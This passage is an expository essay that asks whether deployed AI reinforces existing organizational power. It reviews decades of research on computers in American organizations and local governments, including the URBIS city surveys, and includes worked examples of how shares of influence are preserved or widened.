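# Does Deployed AI Reinforce Whoever Already Holds Organizational Power?

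## What it means for a technology to reinforce organizational power

The reinforcement hypothesis is the claim that a new technology strengthens whoever already controls the organization that adopts it. It grew out of research on computers in American local government during the 1970s. Forecasters had argued since 1958 about who gains power when an organization computerizes, and the hypothesis was one answer. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because companies and public agencies are giving AI systems work that managers, clerks and caseworkers used to do. Some people fear that this will concentrate power among very few people.

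Computing has usually favoured the people already in charge inside an organization, but it has been much less reliable in helping established firms compete with newcomers. Kraemer and King (2003), in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform*, reviewed thirty-five years of research, most of it on American government, and concluded that computers had mainly strengthened existing arrangements, whether centralized or decentralized. The best-known evidence comes from a 1976 study of 42 American cities. In some workplaces, though, a new group gained, and in the personal computer industry Dell, a relative newcomer, took business from older firms. The evidence on recent AI covers only a few years, but the longer record of computing gives a reason to expect that AI will tend to serve those who deploy it. Studies of offices are not enough, however, to show that it will give a handful of people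 lasting control of everyone else.

### Influence over decisions

Organizational power here means influence over decisions. In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl treats power as a relation between actors, who may be people, groups, offices or governments. One actor has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something the second would not otherwise do. Dahl measures this power as the probability that the second acts this way when the first tries to bring it about, minus the probability that the second does so without that attempt. If a tax increase has a 40% chance of passing the Senate after the president appeals for it on television, and a 10% chance without the appeal, the president's influence on that vote is 30 percentage points.

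Dahl also separates the resources an actor can draw on (the base of power) from what the actor does with them (the means) and from the range of responses they affect (the scope). A computer system belongs to the base. A database of every department's overtime adds nothing to a city manager's power until the manager acts on it, say by threatening to cut a budget, and even then the manager may gain power over staffing but not over land-use decisions. Dahl imagines a professor who can bring ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and a police department that can stop about half the students who park nearby from overstaying the legal limit. He thought no one could say which has more power without first finding a way to treat the two relationships as comparable. The claim that computers gave the boss more power is similarly incomplete without specifying over whom and about what.

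A power shift is a gain in one person's or group's influence over decisions at the expense of another's. Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, take this definition from the economist Anthony Downs, who also distinguished two kinds of benefit from computers. As Northrop, Kraemer and colleagues explain, technical payoffs are benefits such as better information and more efficient operations, while power payoffs are changes in who has influence. A technology can produce one without the other. For example, a payroll program may halve the cost of paying employees without changing who influences any decision.

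### Four relations in which power can change

Inside an organization, managers may gain or lose influence over staff, and departments over one another. The organization may gain power over the people it serves, such as customers, patients, and applicants for benefits. A firm may gain an advantage over its rivals. A government may gain power over its citizens, affecting their ability to criticize and replace it, not just how one office handles one person's case.

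An incumbent is a person, group, firm or government that holds a strong position before the technology arrives. Who counts as an incumbent depends on the setting. The sociologists Fligstein and McAdam, in *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, define incumbents as actors with disproportionate influence within a field, a setting in which actors know of one another and compete under shared rules. Challengers are the actors with little influence there. Fields are nested, with an office inside a division, the division inside a firm, and the firm inside a market. The founder of a small company can therefore be both an incumbent in the office and a challenger in the market.

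A technology can also change one of the four relations without changing the others. Kraemer and Dutton give the example of a computer that sends out utility bills, which has no obvious effect on the balance of power between a city's managers, planners and elected officials but may well affect the balance between the city government and the public. Their research deals only with influence inside city governments, and they warn that it is merely suggestive about how those governments stand toward the public or other organizations. This limit matters for later work built on the hypothesis, because evidence that a city manager gained power relative to department heads is not evidence that the city gained power relative to its residents, let alone that large firms will outcompete small ones.

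### Five predictions about who gains

Kraemer and Dutton set out five rival expectations about who gains power from computing. If professional administrators run the computers from a central office, top managers should gain, because they can watch their subordinates more closely and support their recommendations with figures. A second group of writers expected technicians to gain, since only specialists, such as city planners trained in statistics and simulation, understand what a complex system can do. Others expected mayors and councils to gain, because they are legally in charge and could use computers to monitor the bureaucracy or, more directly, to analyse voting patterns and send campaign mail. Pluralists expected many groups to gain at once, because managers, technicians and politicians all make demands on whoever provides the computing. Unlike the others, the reinforcement hypothesis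 names no particular kind of official. On this view, the gains should depend on who controls the technology, which varies from one organization to the next.

| Who gains | What would count for the prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Top managers | Managers gain even where they were weak before | Managers gain only where they already ran things |
| Technicians | Specialists start winning disputes about policy that they used to lose | Specialists run the machines while others still choose what the machines are for |
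| Elected leaders | Mayors and councils gain on appointed officials under every form of government | Elected leaders lose, or gain only where they were already strong |
| Many groups at once | In the same organization, one group's gain goes along with gains for others | Each group's gains are unrelated to the others', or come at their expense |
| Whoever already dominates | The winner changes from place to place, matching the earlier balance of power | A weak group gains at the expense of the dominant one, or the same kind of official wins everywhere |

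Sceptics in the 1970s argued that computers shift no power at all, because computer-based information was crude, often contradictory and easy for decision makers to ignore.

Evidence from one organization can rarely distinguish between these predictions. If managers already run a city and then gain from its computers, the result fits both the top-manager prediction and the reinforcement hypothesis, and only cities with weak managers can separate the two. Averages across cities can also mislead. If managers gain in half the cities and mayors gain in the other half, the gains will look shared, although both groups did not benefit in any single city.

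The reinforcement hypothesis is especially prone to circularity. If investigators infer that a group was already dominant because it won, they make the hypothesis impossible to refute. They need to rank who held power using evidence independent of the outcome, preferably from before the technology arrived, such as formal authority or a record of who prevailed in earlier disputes.

Reinforcement is also easy to confuse with centralization, the movement of decisions toward the top of an organization. In a city government whose departments largely run themselves, reinforcement would make those departments more independent of the centre.

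### Preserving a gap and widening it

"Reinforce" has two meanings, and Kraemer and Dutton use both in a single paragraph. They say computer systems tend to "follow and reinforce the existing pattern" of power, which suggests that everyone's relative position stays the same. Two sentences later, they say computing "accentuates existing inequalities of influence", which means that the powerful gain influence relative to everyone else. Their test, that those in control "should gain and certainly not lose", does not distinguish between these meanings.

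Agre (2002), in *Real-Time Politics*, an essay on the internet and political institutions, distinguishes two related models. The reinforcement model predicts that certain basic features of a political system will stay as they were. In the amplification model, people use a new technology to push harder in the directions they were already pushing. This often produces more of the same. But the forces already at work in an institution may conflict, and some of them belong to challengers, so amplifying them can also break an arrangement that had been stable for years. Amplification in Agre's sense can therefore narrow a gap in power as well as widen it.

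An example with invented numbers can show exactly how preserving a gap in influence differs from widening it. Suppose two groups hold 60% and 40% of the influence over decisions in an organization, and a technology adds new influence equal to 20% of the existing total.

Tannenbaum (1962), in *Control in Organizations*, argues that the total amount of influence in an organization can grow, although many people think of power as a fixed quantity. When a supervisor and staff listen to each other, both have more influence than when they ignore each other. Computers can have a similar effect. Kraemer and King describe financial systems that let superiors watch a department's spending more closely while also giving the department head better control over the details of the budget. Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, returns to the old dispute over whether power in general works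 this way, but the calculation requires only that it sometimes does.

Suppose two groups hold 60 and 40 units of influence, and a technology adds 20 more. If they divide the new units 60 to 40, the stronger group gets 12 and the weaker one gets 8. They now hold 72 and 48 of the 120 units, which is still 60% and 40%, so the technology has reinforced the stronger group's power in the preserving sense.

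Now let them divide the new influence in proportion to the squares of their shares, as a rough stand-in for a head start that helps a group win more than its proportional part. The squares of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.36 and 0.16, so the stronger group takes 0.36/0.52, or about 69%, of the 20 new units. It ends with 73.8 units out of 120, a share of about 61.5%. A second round on the same rule, again adding 20% of the new total, brings it to about 63.3%. Nothing about organizations dictates the choice of squares. The general rule is

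new share = (*s* + *g* × *a*) / (1 + *g*)

where *s* is the group's old share, *g* is the new influence as a fraction of the old total, and *a* is the part of the new influence that the group captures. The share rises whenever *a* is larger than *s*, and falls whenever it is smaller.

In the widening case, the weaker group's influence still grows, from 40 units to about 46 and then to about 53, even as its share drops below 37%. Staff could truthfully tell an interviewer that a new system gave them more say, even though managers had moved further ahead of them. Conversely, if the two groups split the 20 new units equally, the stronger group gains 10 units but its share falls to 58.3%. A finding that those in control gained influence is therefore weak evidence of reinforcement unless we also know how much everyone else gained. Shares matter most where the groups want different things, because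 gaining influence helps a group little in a contested decision if the other side has gained more.

Over a long period, the two meanings lead to very different results. The split stays at 60 to 40 after any number of proportional rounds, but ten rounds of the squared rule raise the stronger group's share to about 82%. Only the widening kind could move a society toward extreme power concentration, in which very few people hold lasting control and almost everyone else has lost any effective political say.

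### Who makes the decisions about computing

Control over computing decisions is the authority to choose what system an organization buys, how its designers build it and who sees its output. Dutton and Kraemer (1977), in *Technology and Urban Management*, explain why this authority should predict who benefits. Information helps people make decisions, justify them and check on subordinates. A computer system changes who receives which information, and how quickly. Whoever controls computing decisions is likely to choose an arrangement that suits their own needs.

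If a city's police department controls the system that records its overtime, the system may do no more than produce correct pay. If the system's designers answer to the city manager, the same records can also be used for a monthly comparison of overtime across all departments, which the manager needs when arguing about budgets. The machine and the data may be identical in both cases. Dutton and Kraemer therefore look at whether top managers take part in computing decisions, how much say the departments have over the design of programs, and whether the hardware sits in one unit under the chief executive or is spread among the departments.

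They also consider other explanations. Perhaps computers serve top managers only once the technology is advanced enough, or mainly in large and growing communities with outside money, or where managers already believe in professional administration. Researchers who find that managers gained power have to rule these out before they attribute the gain to control. Still, control is practical to study because purchase approvals, committee memberships and access rights show who has it, often before anyone knows who has gained power.

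The most informative cases are those where one party holds general power and another controls computing. For example, a strong mayor with no interest in computers might leave them to the finance office. If the finance office then gains power at the mayor's expense, the reinforcement hypothesis is wrong about that city, but the idea that power follows control over computing could still be right. If the mayor gains power anyway, that idea is wrong about the city and the reinforcement hypothesis could still be right. When the mayor also controls the computers, a gain for the mayor is consistent with both.

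Authority over purchase and design also matters less when a tool can do almost anything. Agre distinguishes the power to shape a technology from the uses people find for one that is already general-purpose. A 1970s billing program did what its designers had planned, but a general AI model will draft a manager's performance review or an employee's grievance against that manager, so control also depends on who may use it and for what. An organization that rents such a model leaves much of the design to the company that built it, so that company's influence may grow too.

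## Early forecasts of who would gain from computers, 1958 to 1974

The earliest forecasters based their predictions more on what computers could do than on who would control them. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980's" in the *Harvard Business Review*. They were among the first to use the term "information technology", and they expected the technology to change office work, especially the work of middle managers, as deeply as machinery had changed factory work.

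### Leavitt and Whisler's forecast

Middle managers spent much of their time carrying information between the people who ran daily operations and the people at the top. Leavitt and Whisler thought computers would take over this work. A computer would track operations, settle routine cases by rule and pass exceptions to top managers. Top managers would also receive information faster and from the whole company at once, so they would have less reason to leave decisions to others. Leavitt and Whisler therefore expected top managers to take back decisions they had delegated and to do more of the planning and innovation.

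Middle management would then split. Most of the remaining middle managers would do more structured, routine work and sink towards the operating level, while a smaller number would rise into more creative jobs. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, sum up several such forecasts by comparing the resulting organization to an hourglass, with some senior managers in the top half, many clerks and first-line supervisors in the bottom half, and few middle managers.

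Under this forecast, the same group gains from computers in every organization, even in companies whose division heads already run their own affairs. In those companies, the reinforcement hypothesis predicts that the division heads will gain instead.

Zannetos and Sertel (1970), in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, list Jay Forrester among those who instead expected decentralization, because of social pressures and the need to give individuals a reason to innovate. John Dearden expected top managers to delegate about as much as before.

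Zannetos and Sertel thought the effect of a computer would depend on why a company had delegated decisions. If head office had been unable to process so much detail, a computer would remove that limit and decisions would move up. If head office did not understand local conditions and local managers had to learn about them by experiment, a computer might help those managers learn more and decide more for themselves. This argument is better than either general forecast because it explains how the same machine could have opposite effects in two companies.

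### Downs on power in city government

Anthony Downs took up the question for city governments in a 1967 article on urban data systems, which pool computer records about a city's people, economy and services. In it, he distinguished technical payoffs from power payoffs. As Dutton and Kraemer explain, Downs asked which groups gain power when a city uses computers and which groups control the computing, since the groups in control are likely to be the ones that gain.

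Downs expected city planners and budget officials to end up favouring centralized data systems, partly because controlling information that every operating department needed would let them take some of the departments' power. A department that is the only source of figures on its own work can use them to defend its budget, but it loses that advantage once a central system also holds the figures.

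Dutton and Kraemer, who drew on Downs, expected top managers to gain where the systems supplied them with information. They expected lower-level managers and staff to lose, along with public agencies' clients and "lay policy officials", such as part-time council members who have no staff to check a manager's figures. Downs also expected managers' values to matter. Managers committed to administrative reform, the movement to replace political machines with professional administration, would see how computers could help them. Old-style political managers would be less likely to see this or to have much reason to push for the information.

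Downs gave ambition a larger role than Leavitt and Whisler did. In his account, officials want data systems partly to gain power over one another, so the outcome depends on who wins that contest. His view is close to the reinforcement hypothesis, although he still expected particular kinds of official to gain more than others.

### The forecast of rule by technicians

Some writers expected the experts themselves to gain. Kraemer and Dutton associate this view with the French thinker Jacques Ellul, whose book on technology appeared in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, and the American sociologist Daniel Bell, who published *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* in 1973. In this view, specialists control a system's design and use because of their knowledge, and everyone else, including their nominal superiors, comes to depend on them.

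Zannetos and Sertel conceded that ambitious people in charge of a large computer centre could use their control of information to influence decisions, and even to distort the whole organization. But they saw no fundamental reason why this should happen. They compared these people to the custodians of a power plant, who could cut off everyone's heat in winter, though few use that threat to get their way.

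The comparison works well for a computer centre that prints the payroll, but less well for a planner whose model predicts the effects of a housing policy, because the planner chooses the assumptions and few elected officials can check them. Dependence on technicians is probably most dangerous where their judgements can be mistaken for calculations.

### Whisler's companies

Whisler later studied companies that had installed computers. Zannetos and Sertel quote him as saying that he saw a change every time, and that "it's always in the direction of centralization". His best-known evidence, published in 1970, came from interviews in 19 insurance companies. Pinsonneault and Kraemer summarize the finding as fewer levels of managers and more centralized decisions.

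In Whisler's own counts, five companies reported fewer levels of management after computerizing, two reported more, and eleven reported no change. Where the number of levels changed, it usually fell, as Leavitt and Whisler had predicted. But most of the companies kept the same number, which is poor support for the idea that computers were about to eliminate much of middle management. Whisler also used organization charts to compare the average span of control, meaning the number of people who report directly to one manager, in 48 departments that computers had affected. It fell in 19 departments, rose in 15 and stayed the same in 14.

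Researchers also disagreed about how to measure centralization. In work published in 1967, Whisler treated it as a sign of centralization when a larger share of salaries went to the top few per cent of the management hierarchy. Zannetos and Sertel objected that this share could also rise when a company delegates. If a chief executive gives more authority to the executives just below and pays them more for it, the top group's share goes up even though decisions have moved down.

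One of Whisler's companies was decentralizing as a matter of policy, yet his measure showed one of its divisions becoming more centralized. Zannetos and Sertel thought both could be true, because the division's heads may have taken decisions away from both head office and their own subordinates. A single score for "centralization" would not show that the division heads had gained power from both.

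Insurance was also an unusually favourable setting for the forecast, because the companies sold standard policies through repetitive procedures. Zannetos and Sertel argued that insurers had always had good reason to centralize and had lacked only the capacity to process the paperwork. Delehanty studied nine life insurance firms and found a centralizing trend between home and field offices, but none elsewhere. He explained that people below the very top had made hardly any significant decisions, so there was little to recentralize.

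If that is right, computers in insurance helped people who were already in charge. This result fits Leavitt and Whisler's forecast and the reinforcement hypothesis equally well.

### Companies and agencies that went the other way

Researchers who looked outside insurance often found more managers, or managers with more to decide. Lee (1964) compared the workforce of a shoe manufacturer before and after it computerized its merchandising and production planning. Clerical staff fell by 17%, while managerial staff grew by more than 22%. Meyer (1968) studied 254 city, county and state governments and found that those with more automation tended to have more levels of hierarchy, especially among middle managers.

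Klatzky (1970) studied 53 state employment agencies and expected computers to let top officials make decisions they had previously left to lower levels. Instead, Klatzky found that more automated agencies delegated more, and explained this by a "cascade". Automation takes routine tasks off the lowest managers, their superiors notice the spare time and hand down some of their own work, and the process repeats at each level up to the top. The explanation is plausible but indirect, since the agencies automated only their most routine tasks and Klatzky was measuring where officials made decisions of a quite different kind.

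More delegation does not always give subordinates more freedom. The management scholar James Emery criticized the argument that computers promote decentralization by letting top managers monitor subordinates closely. A subordinate who is free only to take the action that a watching superior would approve has not gained much power, even if their formal authority has grown. Dutton and Kraemer's reading of the early research supports this concern, concluding that computers generally gave superiors more control over subordinates, particularly at the lower levels, between supervisors and clerks. This shift in power differs from the one Leavitt and Whisler described, in which middle managers lose the most.

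In 1966, Klahr and Leavitt wrote in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* that computers had changed many routine jobs but had hardly affected top managers' jobs, and that "middle line managers have not been swept away". Companies were centralizing information, but it was less clear that they were centralizing decisions. Some used a central store of data to make decisions centrally, while others let people at every level use it to make the same decisions as before, or more of them.

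At Westinghouse, the electrical manufacturer, more than 100 sales offices could send orders to a central computer. The computer found the warehouse nearest the customer that held the goods, prepared the shipping instructions and invoice, updated the stock records and worked out how much to reorder. It usually began sending instructions to the warehouse within three seconds. Klahr and Leavitt say the system replaced a large group of clerks, inventory controllers and supervisors. This closely matched the 1958 forecast, but at a low level of the company and for a task with clear rules.

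Klahr and Leavitt argued that managers higher in the organization deal with problems nobody has defined yet, and that the programs of the time were too narrowly focused for that. Even a program for scheduling work on a shop floor might miss things a good foreman notices. They expected more flexible programs to arrive, and Leavitt, admitting that he was being defensive, pointed out that it was still 1966, not 1986. This is a fair defence of the timing, but not of the claim that computers centralize wherever companies install them, which was already failing for the computers in use. Pinsonneault and Kraemer later concluded that the number of middle managers could rise or fall, depending on who controlled decisions about computing and about the organization more generally.

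### Government agencies and the Soviet Union

The evidence from government counted most against the forecast that technicians would rule. In 1972 the political scientist Alan Westin published his case studies of computing in American federal, state and local agencies. Kraemer and Dutton quote his conclusion that computers had consolidated governmental power rather than redistributing it. Westin also did not see "the slightest sign" that information specialists were displacing the established top and middle managers.

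This rules out a takeover by specialists in the agencies he studied, but specialists could still have made smaller gains. A data processing manager can win several arguments about which reports to produce, and a planner can become the person everyone consults about population forecasts, without either displacing the head of the agency.

Kraemer and Dutton cite Westin on two sides of the debate. They list him among the sceptics who thought that computing did not shift power at all, but they also use his case studies to support the reinforcement hypothesis. "Consolidating" could mean that established managers merely kept their position, which would support the sceptics, or that computers made them harder to challenge, which would support reinforcement. Westin's summary does not make clear which happened.

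Kenneth Laudon's 1974 study covered four information systems in social services and law enforcement. Two led to more centralized bureaucracies, one led to decentralization, and one made no significant difference. Attewell and Rule (1984), in *Computing and Organizations*, mention Laudon among those who thought computers centralize power, while Kraemer and Dutton cite him on how an organization influences its use of technology. The four cases give some support to each reading. They are evidence against any forecast of one universal result, but they are far too few to establish how common each result is.

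In work published between 1973 and 1977, Erik Hoffmann studied the Soviet Union, which Kraemer and Dutton call the classic case for people who forecast a technocratic elite. He concluded that information technology was unlikely to change the basic features of the Soviet political system or the central values of the Communist Party's leaders. He expected the leaders to use computerized systems to pursue their traditional goals. If so, they could take the specialists' help without giving up control. But this was partly a prediction about a closed political system, so it is weaker evidence than a record of disputes that the specialists had won or lost.

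Kraemer and Dutton also report that computer systems in American local government were fragmented and decentralized, while those in Germany and Scandinavia were integrated and centralized, in each case matching the political setting. This is good evidence that governments choose computers to suit the way they already work, but it doesn't show whether anyone's influence changed afterwards.

### What the early evidence could not settle

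By the mid-1970s the general forecast of centralization looked doubtful, and there was little sign that technicians were becoming a new ruling class. Downs's idea that power goes to whoever controls computing had held up better, partly because nobody had tested it properly. A proper test would have required finding out who controlled computing in many organizations and whether those people had gained power.

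Most of the early researchers studied a few organizations or a single industry, and relied heavily on what managers told them. Case studies can show that a computer system may centralize decisions, and how, but not how often this happens. Interviews can mislead because a manager who has just bought a computer has reason to say it improved control, and a subordinate may not know which decisions are now made elsewhere in the organization.

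The studies also measured different things. Pinsonneault and Kraemer found that only one of the studies reporting a decline in middle managers, by Hoos in 1960, defined "middle manager". A first-level supervisor and a manager just below the executives might both count as "middle", although a computer could easily help one at the other's expense.

In 1984, Attewell and Rule still called the evidence "fragmentary and very mixed." They were puzzled that so many people treated the effects of computers as a foregone conclusion, to be deduced from general principles, and they asked for comparative research on representative samples of organizations. A team that included Kraemer and Dutton had begun to collect data on American local government on a larger scale in 1975, when it sent a survey to every city of at least 50,000 people and every county of at least 100,000.

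## The surveys of American cities that produced the reinforcement finding, 1975 to 1982

The 1975 survey was part of the Urban Information Systems project, or URBIS, which a group at the University of California, Irvine, ran with National Science Foundation funding. The project grew out of a federal programme that spent $30 million helping cities computerize and chose six of them to build model systems. Kraemer (2004), in *Rob Kling Remembered*, recalls visiting the cities that had applied and lost, and finding that some were doing better with their computers than the winners. The foundation would not pay for an evaluation of another agency's programme, but it agreed to fund a broad study of computing in American cities.

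The researchers had planned to survey about 300 cities. The foundation's reviewers wanted them to study about 50 and spend much more time in each, because the subject was new. They did both, with a mail survey in 1975 and fieldwork in 42 cities in 1976. The survey showed who received information from the computers. The much smaller fieldwork study produced the finding that computers reinforce existing power.

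### Whom the computers supplied with information

Dutton and Kraemer used the mail survey to study management-oriented computing, the degree to which an organization's computer systems give its top managers information. The team sent questionnaires to the chief executives and computing managers of 403 cities and 310 counties. About 80% of the cities and 70% of the counties replied. A chief executive could be an elected mayor, an appointed city manager or the equivalent county official, but not a council member or department head.

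Dutton and Kraemer (1978), in *Management Utilization of Computers in American Local Governments*, found few of the systems built around mathematical models that many writers at the time expected managers to use. Of the 713 governments, only 80 had a working model for forecasting revenue and only 30 had one of urban development. San Francisco built a simulation of its housing market but abandoned it because the results did not justify the work of keeping the data current.

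Managers mostly used by-products of routine record-keeping, such as figures on current budget balances, vacant posts and sick leave by department. Even unsophisticated information could be useful. A manager could see from a list of employees ranked by salary, for example, that police officers dominated the top of the pay scale.

Dutton and Kraemer scored each government by averaging the chief executive's answers to two questions about how often departments provided the executive with computer-generated reports and how often the executive's staff used computer-generated information to prepare reports. Each answer ran from 0 for "never" to 4 for "very often". About 44% of executives said they received such reports often or very often, and 56% said their staff used the information that often. The index therefore measures how often computer-generated information reached executives and their staff,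 not whether executives prevailed in disputes with the council.

To look for signs of power, Dutton and Kraemer separately asked executives whether computers had changed the relationship between supervisors and staff in the departments that used them. Seventy per cent saw no change, 28% thought supervisors had gained control and 2% thought they had lost it.

Executives with higher scores on the index were more likely to report a gain in control, but the correlation was only 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 6%. Executives who like computers might report both more use and more benefits, so Dutton and Kraemer adjusted for how strongly each executive supported computing. The correlation fell to 0.15, or about 2% of the variation. The index correlated more strongly with better information for decisions, at 0.35 before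 the adjustment and 0.24 after it.

Dutton and Kraemer inferred from these results that top managers had gained control over lower-level managers, staff, council members and citizens. But the survey question covered only supervisors and staff inside departments. For council members, the main survey evidence was that they received computer-generated reports less often than executives did. Dutton and Kraemer described their support for the power-shift hypothesis as indirect, which is fair.

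Rob Kling, a computer scientist on the team, distrusted the executives' answers altogether. He thought the executives were too positive to know what was really happening with their systems, and Kraemer recalls that Kling suspected them of repeating the popular press. In his own interviews, Kling kept asking people how a computer helped, what it had changed and what they disliked about it, and he often heard a less positive account.

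### Advanced technology and control over design

The survey provides better evidence on why computers served top managers more in some governments than in others. The table gives the correlations Dutton and Kraemer found between several features of a government and its score for management-oriented computing.

| Feature of the government | Correlation with management-oriented computing |
|---|---|
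| Chief executive's support for computing | 0.33 |
| Top managers' control over decisions to expand computing | 0.24 |
| Professional management practices, such as written objectives | 0.16 |
| Six measures of how advanced the computing was | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| Departments designing or programming their own applications, cities | −0.20 |
| Departments designing or programming their own applications, counties | 0.01 |

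More advanced computing did not itself favour managers. None of the six measures of computing, which included memory, the operating system and the number of applications in use, was more than weakly related to the information reaching the top. This counts against the 1958 forecast that the machines' growing capacity would draw information and decisions upwards. Dutton and Kraemer suggested that managers' values and control over decisions might matter at least as much as the technology, but they acknowledged that too few governments might have reached the level of sophistication at which it would make a difference. If so, we can learn little from the result about far more capable systems.

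To gauge whether user departments controlled design, the researchers asked computing managers whether departments had designed or programmed any of their own applications in the previous two years. Cities where departments had done so tended to score lower on management-oriented computing, meaning that their systems served top managers less. This is what one would expect if departments design systems for their own needs. Counties showed no such relationship.

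The city result is less vulnerable to one person's bias than the larger correlations in the table, because someone other than the chief executive answered the questions about departmental design. The chief executives reported their own support for computing, their use of its reports and much of their control over it, so a chief executive's enthusiasm could have inflated all three measures.

The formal organization of a city's computer installations was almost unrelated to management-oriented computing. Management-oriented computing had a correlation of −0.01 with the number of separate installations and 0.06 with the presence of an independent installation under the chief executive. Authority over what to build seems to have mattered more than possession of the hardware.

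All these relationships are weak. Dutton and Kraemer's best combination of predictors accounted for only 16% of the variation among governments. They concluded that managers' values and control acted more to speed up or slow down change than as a precondition for it. A single staff member who knew what the manager needed and what the existing records could provide might be enough to redirect a government's computing. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a manager who receives useful reports may then start to support computing and take more interest in controlling it.

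### Gains and losses in 42 cities

The fieldwork came closer to measuring influence itself, and Kraemer and Dutton used it to test their five predictions about who gains. All 42 cities had more than 50,000 people and already used computers. The team chose them to differ in their computing policies, such as how much they decentralized computing and involved users in design. On average, they were somewhat more automated than other American cities of that size.

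Six investigators, including Kraemer and Dutton, carried out the visits, usually with two people covering each city. They interviewed officials, searched records and wrote a case history of how the city used its computers. They then judged whether computing had increased, decreased or not affected the influence of each kind of official. When two investigators disagreed, they went back to the case history.

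The surveys first found that officials did not use computers very much. Planners were the main users of pooled data on the city and its people, but only about 10% of cities had any one kind of official who used such data as a general practice. Officials made more use of records of the government's own operations. In about half the cities, managers generally used these records to monitor departments, make decisions and support their positions on policy. Low use limits how much power computers could have shifted, and Kraemer and Dutton described the shifts as subtle and limited.

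At least one official gained influence in 54% of the cities, and at least one lost it in 27%. Planners and top managers each gained influence in about 27%, mayors in 19% and department heads in 18%. City councils did worst, losing influence in 20% of the cities and gaining it in 5%. The sample is small, so 27% is about eleven cities and 5% is about two.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the definition of a power shift, which requires one person to gain at another's expense. Kraemer and Dutton reported some effect on influence in about 80% of cities in one passage and in over 75% in another. Since 54% and 27% add up to 81%, very few cities, perhaps two or three at most, can have had both a recorded winner and loser.

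Two explanations are plausible. Computers may have increased the total influence in a city. Or the investigators may have scored officials as unaffected when their own influence stayed the same but a rival's grew, in which case the ratings miss some of the losers.

### How the researchers separated reinforcement from shared gains

So far, the results seemed to favour the pluralist prediction that many groups gain at once. No kind of official gained in much more than a quarter of the cities, and several kinds gained in some cities. In cities where planners used computers heavily, managers, mayors and council members were also likely to do so.

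The same overall percentages can come from very different patterns. For example, a survey might cover 20 strong-mayor cities, where an elected mayor runs the administration, and 20 council-manager cities, where the elected council hires a professional manager to run it. If mayors gain influence in 10 of the strong-mayor cities, managers gain in 10 of the council-manager cities, and neither gains anywhere else, then each gains in 25% of the 40 cities. The gains look evenly shared, although in each case the gain went to the official who was already dominant.

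Two correlations reveal the difference. The first is between the two officials' gains, and it is positive if they tend to gain in the same cities. The second is between a mayor's gain and having a mayor-led government. The table compares the example with two other invented patterns that also produce 25% for each official.

| Pattern in 40 invented cities | Correlation between mayors' and managers' gains | Correlation between mayors' gains and mayor-led government |
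|---|---|---|
| Only the dominant official gains, in 10 of 20 cities of each kind | −0.33 | 0.58 |
| Both officials gain together, in 5 of 20 cities of each kind | 1 | 0 |
| The dominant official gains in 7 of 20 cities and the other in 3 of 20, with both gaining in 1 city of each kind | −0.07 | 0.23 |

Kraemer and Dutton made the first comparison in their 42 cities and found that one official's gains were largely independent of another's. This ruled out a general pattern of shared gains. It also did not match the strict version of reinforcement, which would have produced a clearly negative correlation. The third pattern, in which the dominant official tended to gain but with many exceptions, comes closest to the results.

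The second comparison suggested reinforcement, since mayors tended to gain influence in strong-mayor cities and managers in council-manager cities. In larger cities, where departments usually had more independence, influence shifted from the top manager towards planners and the operating departments. Managers were also less likely to gain influence where mayors and councils had a say in computing decisions, as one would expect if power follows control over computing.

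This evidence is not circular, because a city's form of government does not depend on the ratings. It also counts against the prediction that top managers gain everywhere, since managers did not generally gain in the large cities where mayors and departments were strong.

Still, the evidence is thin. With 42 cities, a correlation must reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the correlation of 0.23 in the third row would not be. Strong-mayor cities also tended to be larger, and Kraemer and Dutton correlated the gains with one feature at a time, so some of the apparent effect of the form of government may be an effect of size.

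The investigators also knew each city's form of government when they rated its officials. Someone who expects a strong mayor to make good use of a computer may be quicker to notice it. Using two raters per city guarded against one person's carelessness, but not against an expectation they shared. The team also made only one set of visits, so to judge change over time it had to reconstruct earlier influence from interviews and records. Kraemer and Dutton acknowledged this problem and hoped that other researchers would try different measures.

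### Computers and services to residents

Kling and Kraemer (1981), in *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, turned from officials' influence over one another to what governments did for and to their residents with computers. Under the view they called managerial rationalism, governments would favour systems that served citizens directly and gave them more choices, whereas under reinforcement they would mainly computerize routine administration, basic services such as policing, and control over departments and the recipients of social services.

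Kraemer and Kling (1985), in *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, describe the method in detail. They listed 264 computer applications that at least one American local government had used, and checked which of them each government had adopted. The average city had 31. They sorted the applications by whether each mainly supported direct services or internal administration, and by how much control it gave the government over residents or its own employees. For example, a system for dispatching fire engines helps deliver a service, while one for finding people with unpaid traffic tickets helps the police and courts control the public.

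| Kind of application | Share of the national list | Average share in cities |
|---|---|---|
| Direct services, high control over residents | 20% | 20% |
| Direct services, low control over residents | 19% | 10% |
| Administration, high control over employees | 21% | 19% |
| Administration, low control over employees | 40% | 51% |

Cities chose only about half as many low-control service applications as one would expect from the national list. As a result, about two-thirds of their direct-service systems were high-control, compared with about half of those on the list. Counties, which often had to provide welfare and public hospitals, devoted 16% of their applications to low-control services.

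The biggest difference was in low-control administration, which is mostly record-keeping, printing and calculation. Cities bought slightly fewer systems for controlling their own employees than expected from the list. The figures are therefore better evidence that governments wanted efficiency than that they wanted control.

Control over computing decisions had a small effect here too. In cities where the finance department ran the computers, low-control services made up 7.6% of applications, compared with 10.3% where an independent computing department served everyone. In a city with 31 applications, that difference amounts to less than one application.

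Federal funding changed what local governments built without changing their priorities. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, it helped them build both police systems and systems for referring people to social services. When the funding ended, they did not keep up their support for the referral systems, but they continued to invest in computing that matched their main concerns.

"Reinforcement" has a different meaning in these findings than in the 42-city study. They show that governments automated what they already did, and Kling and Kraemer accepted that many residents had long wanted basic services, efficiency and law enforcement. But the research did not measure whether residents had lost influence over their governments. If a city buys a police database because voters demand more policing, the purchase reflects the voters' influence and also increases the city's power over the people in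 the database.

The comparison also depends on the list, which counted small and huge programs equally and included only applications that some local government had already used. If every government had neglected a useful service to residents, it would not have been on the list.

### Whether the hypothesis could have failed

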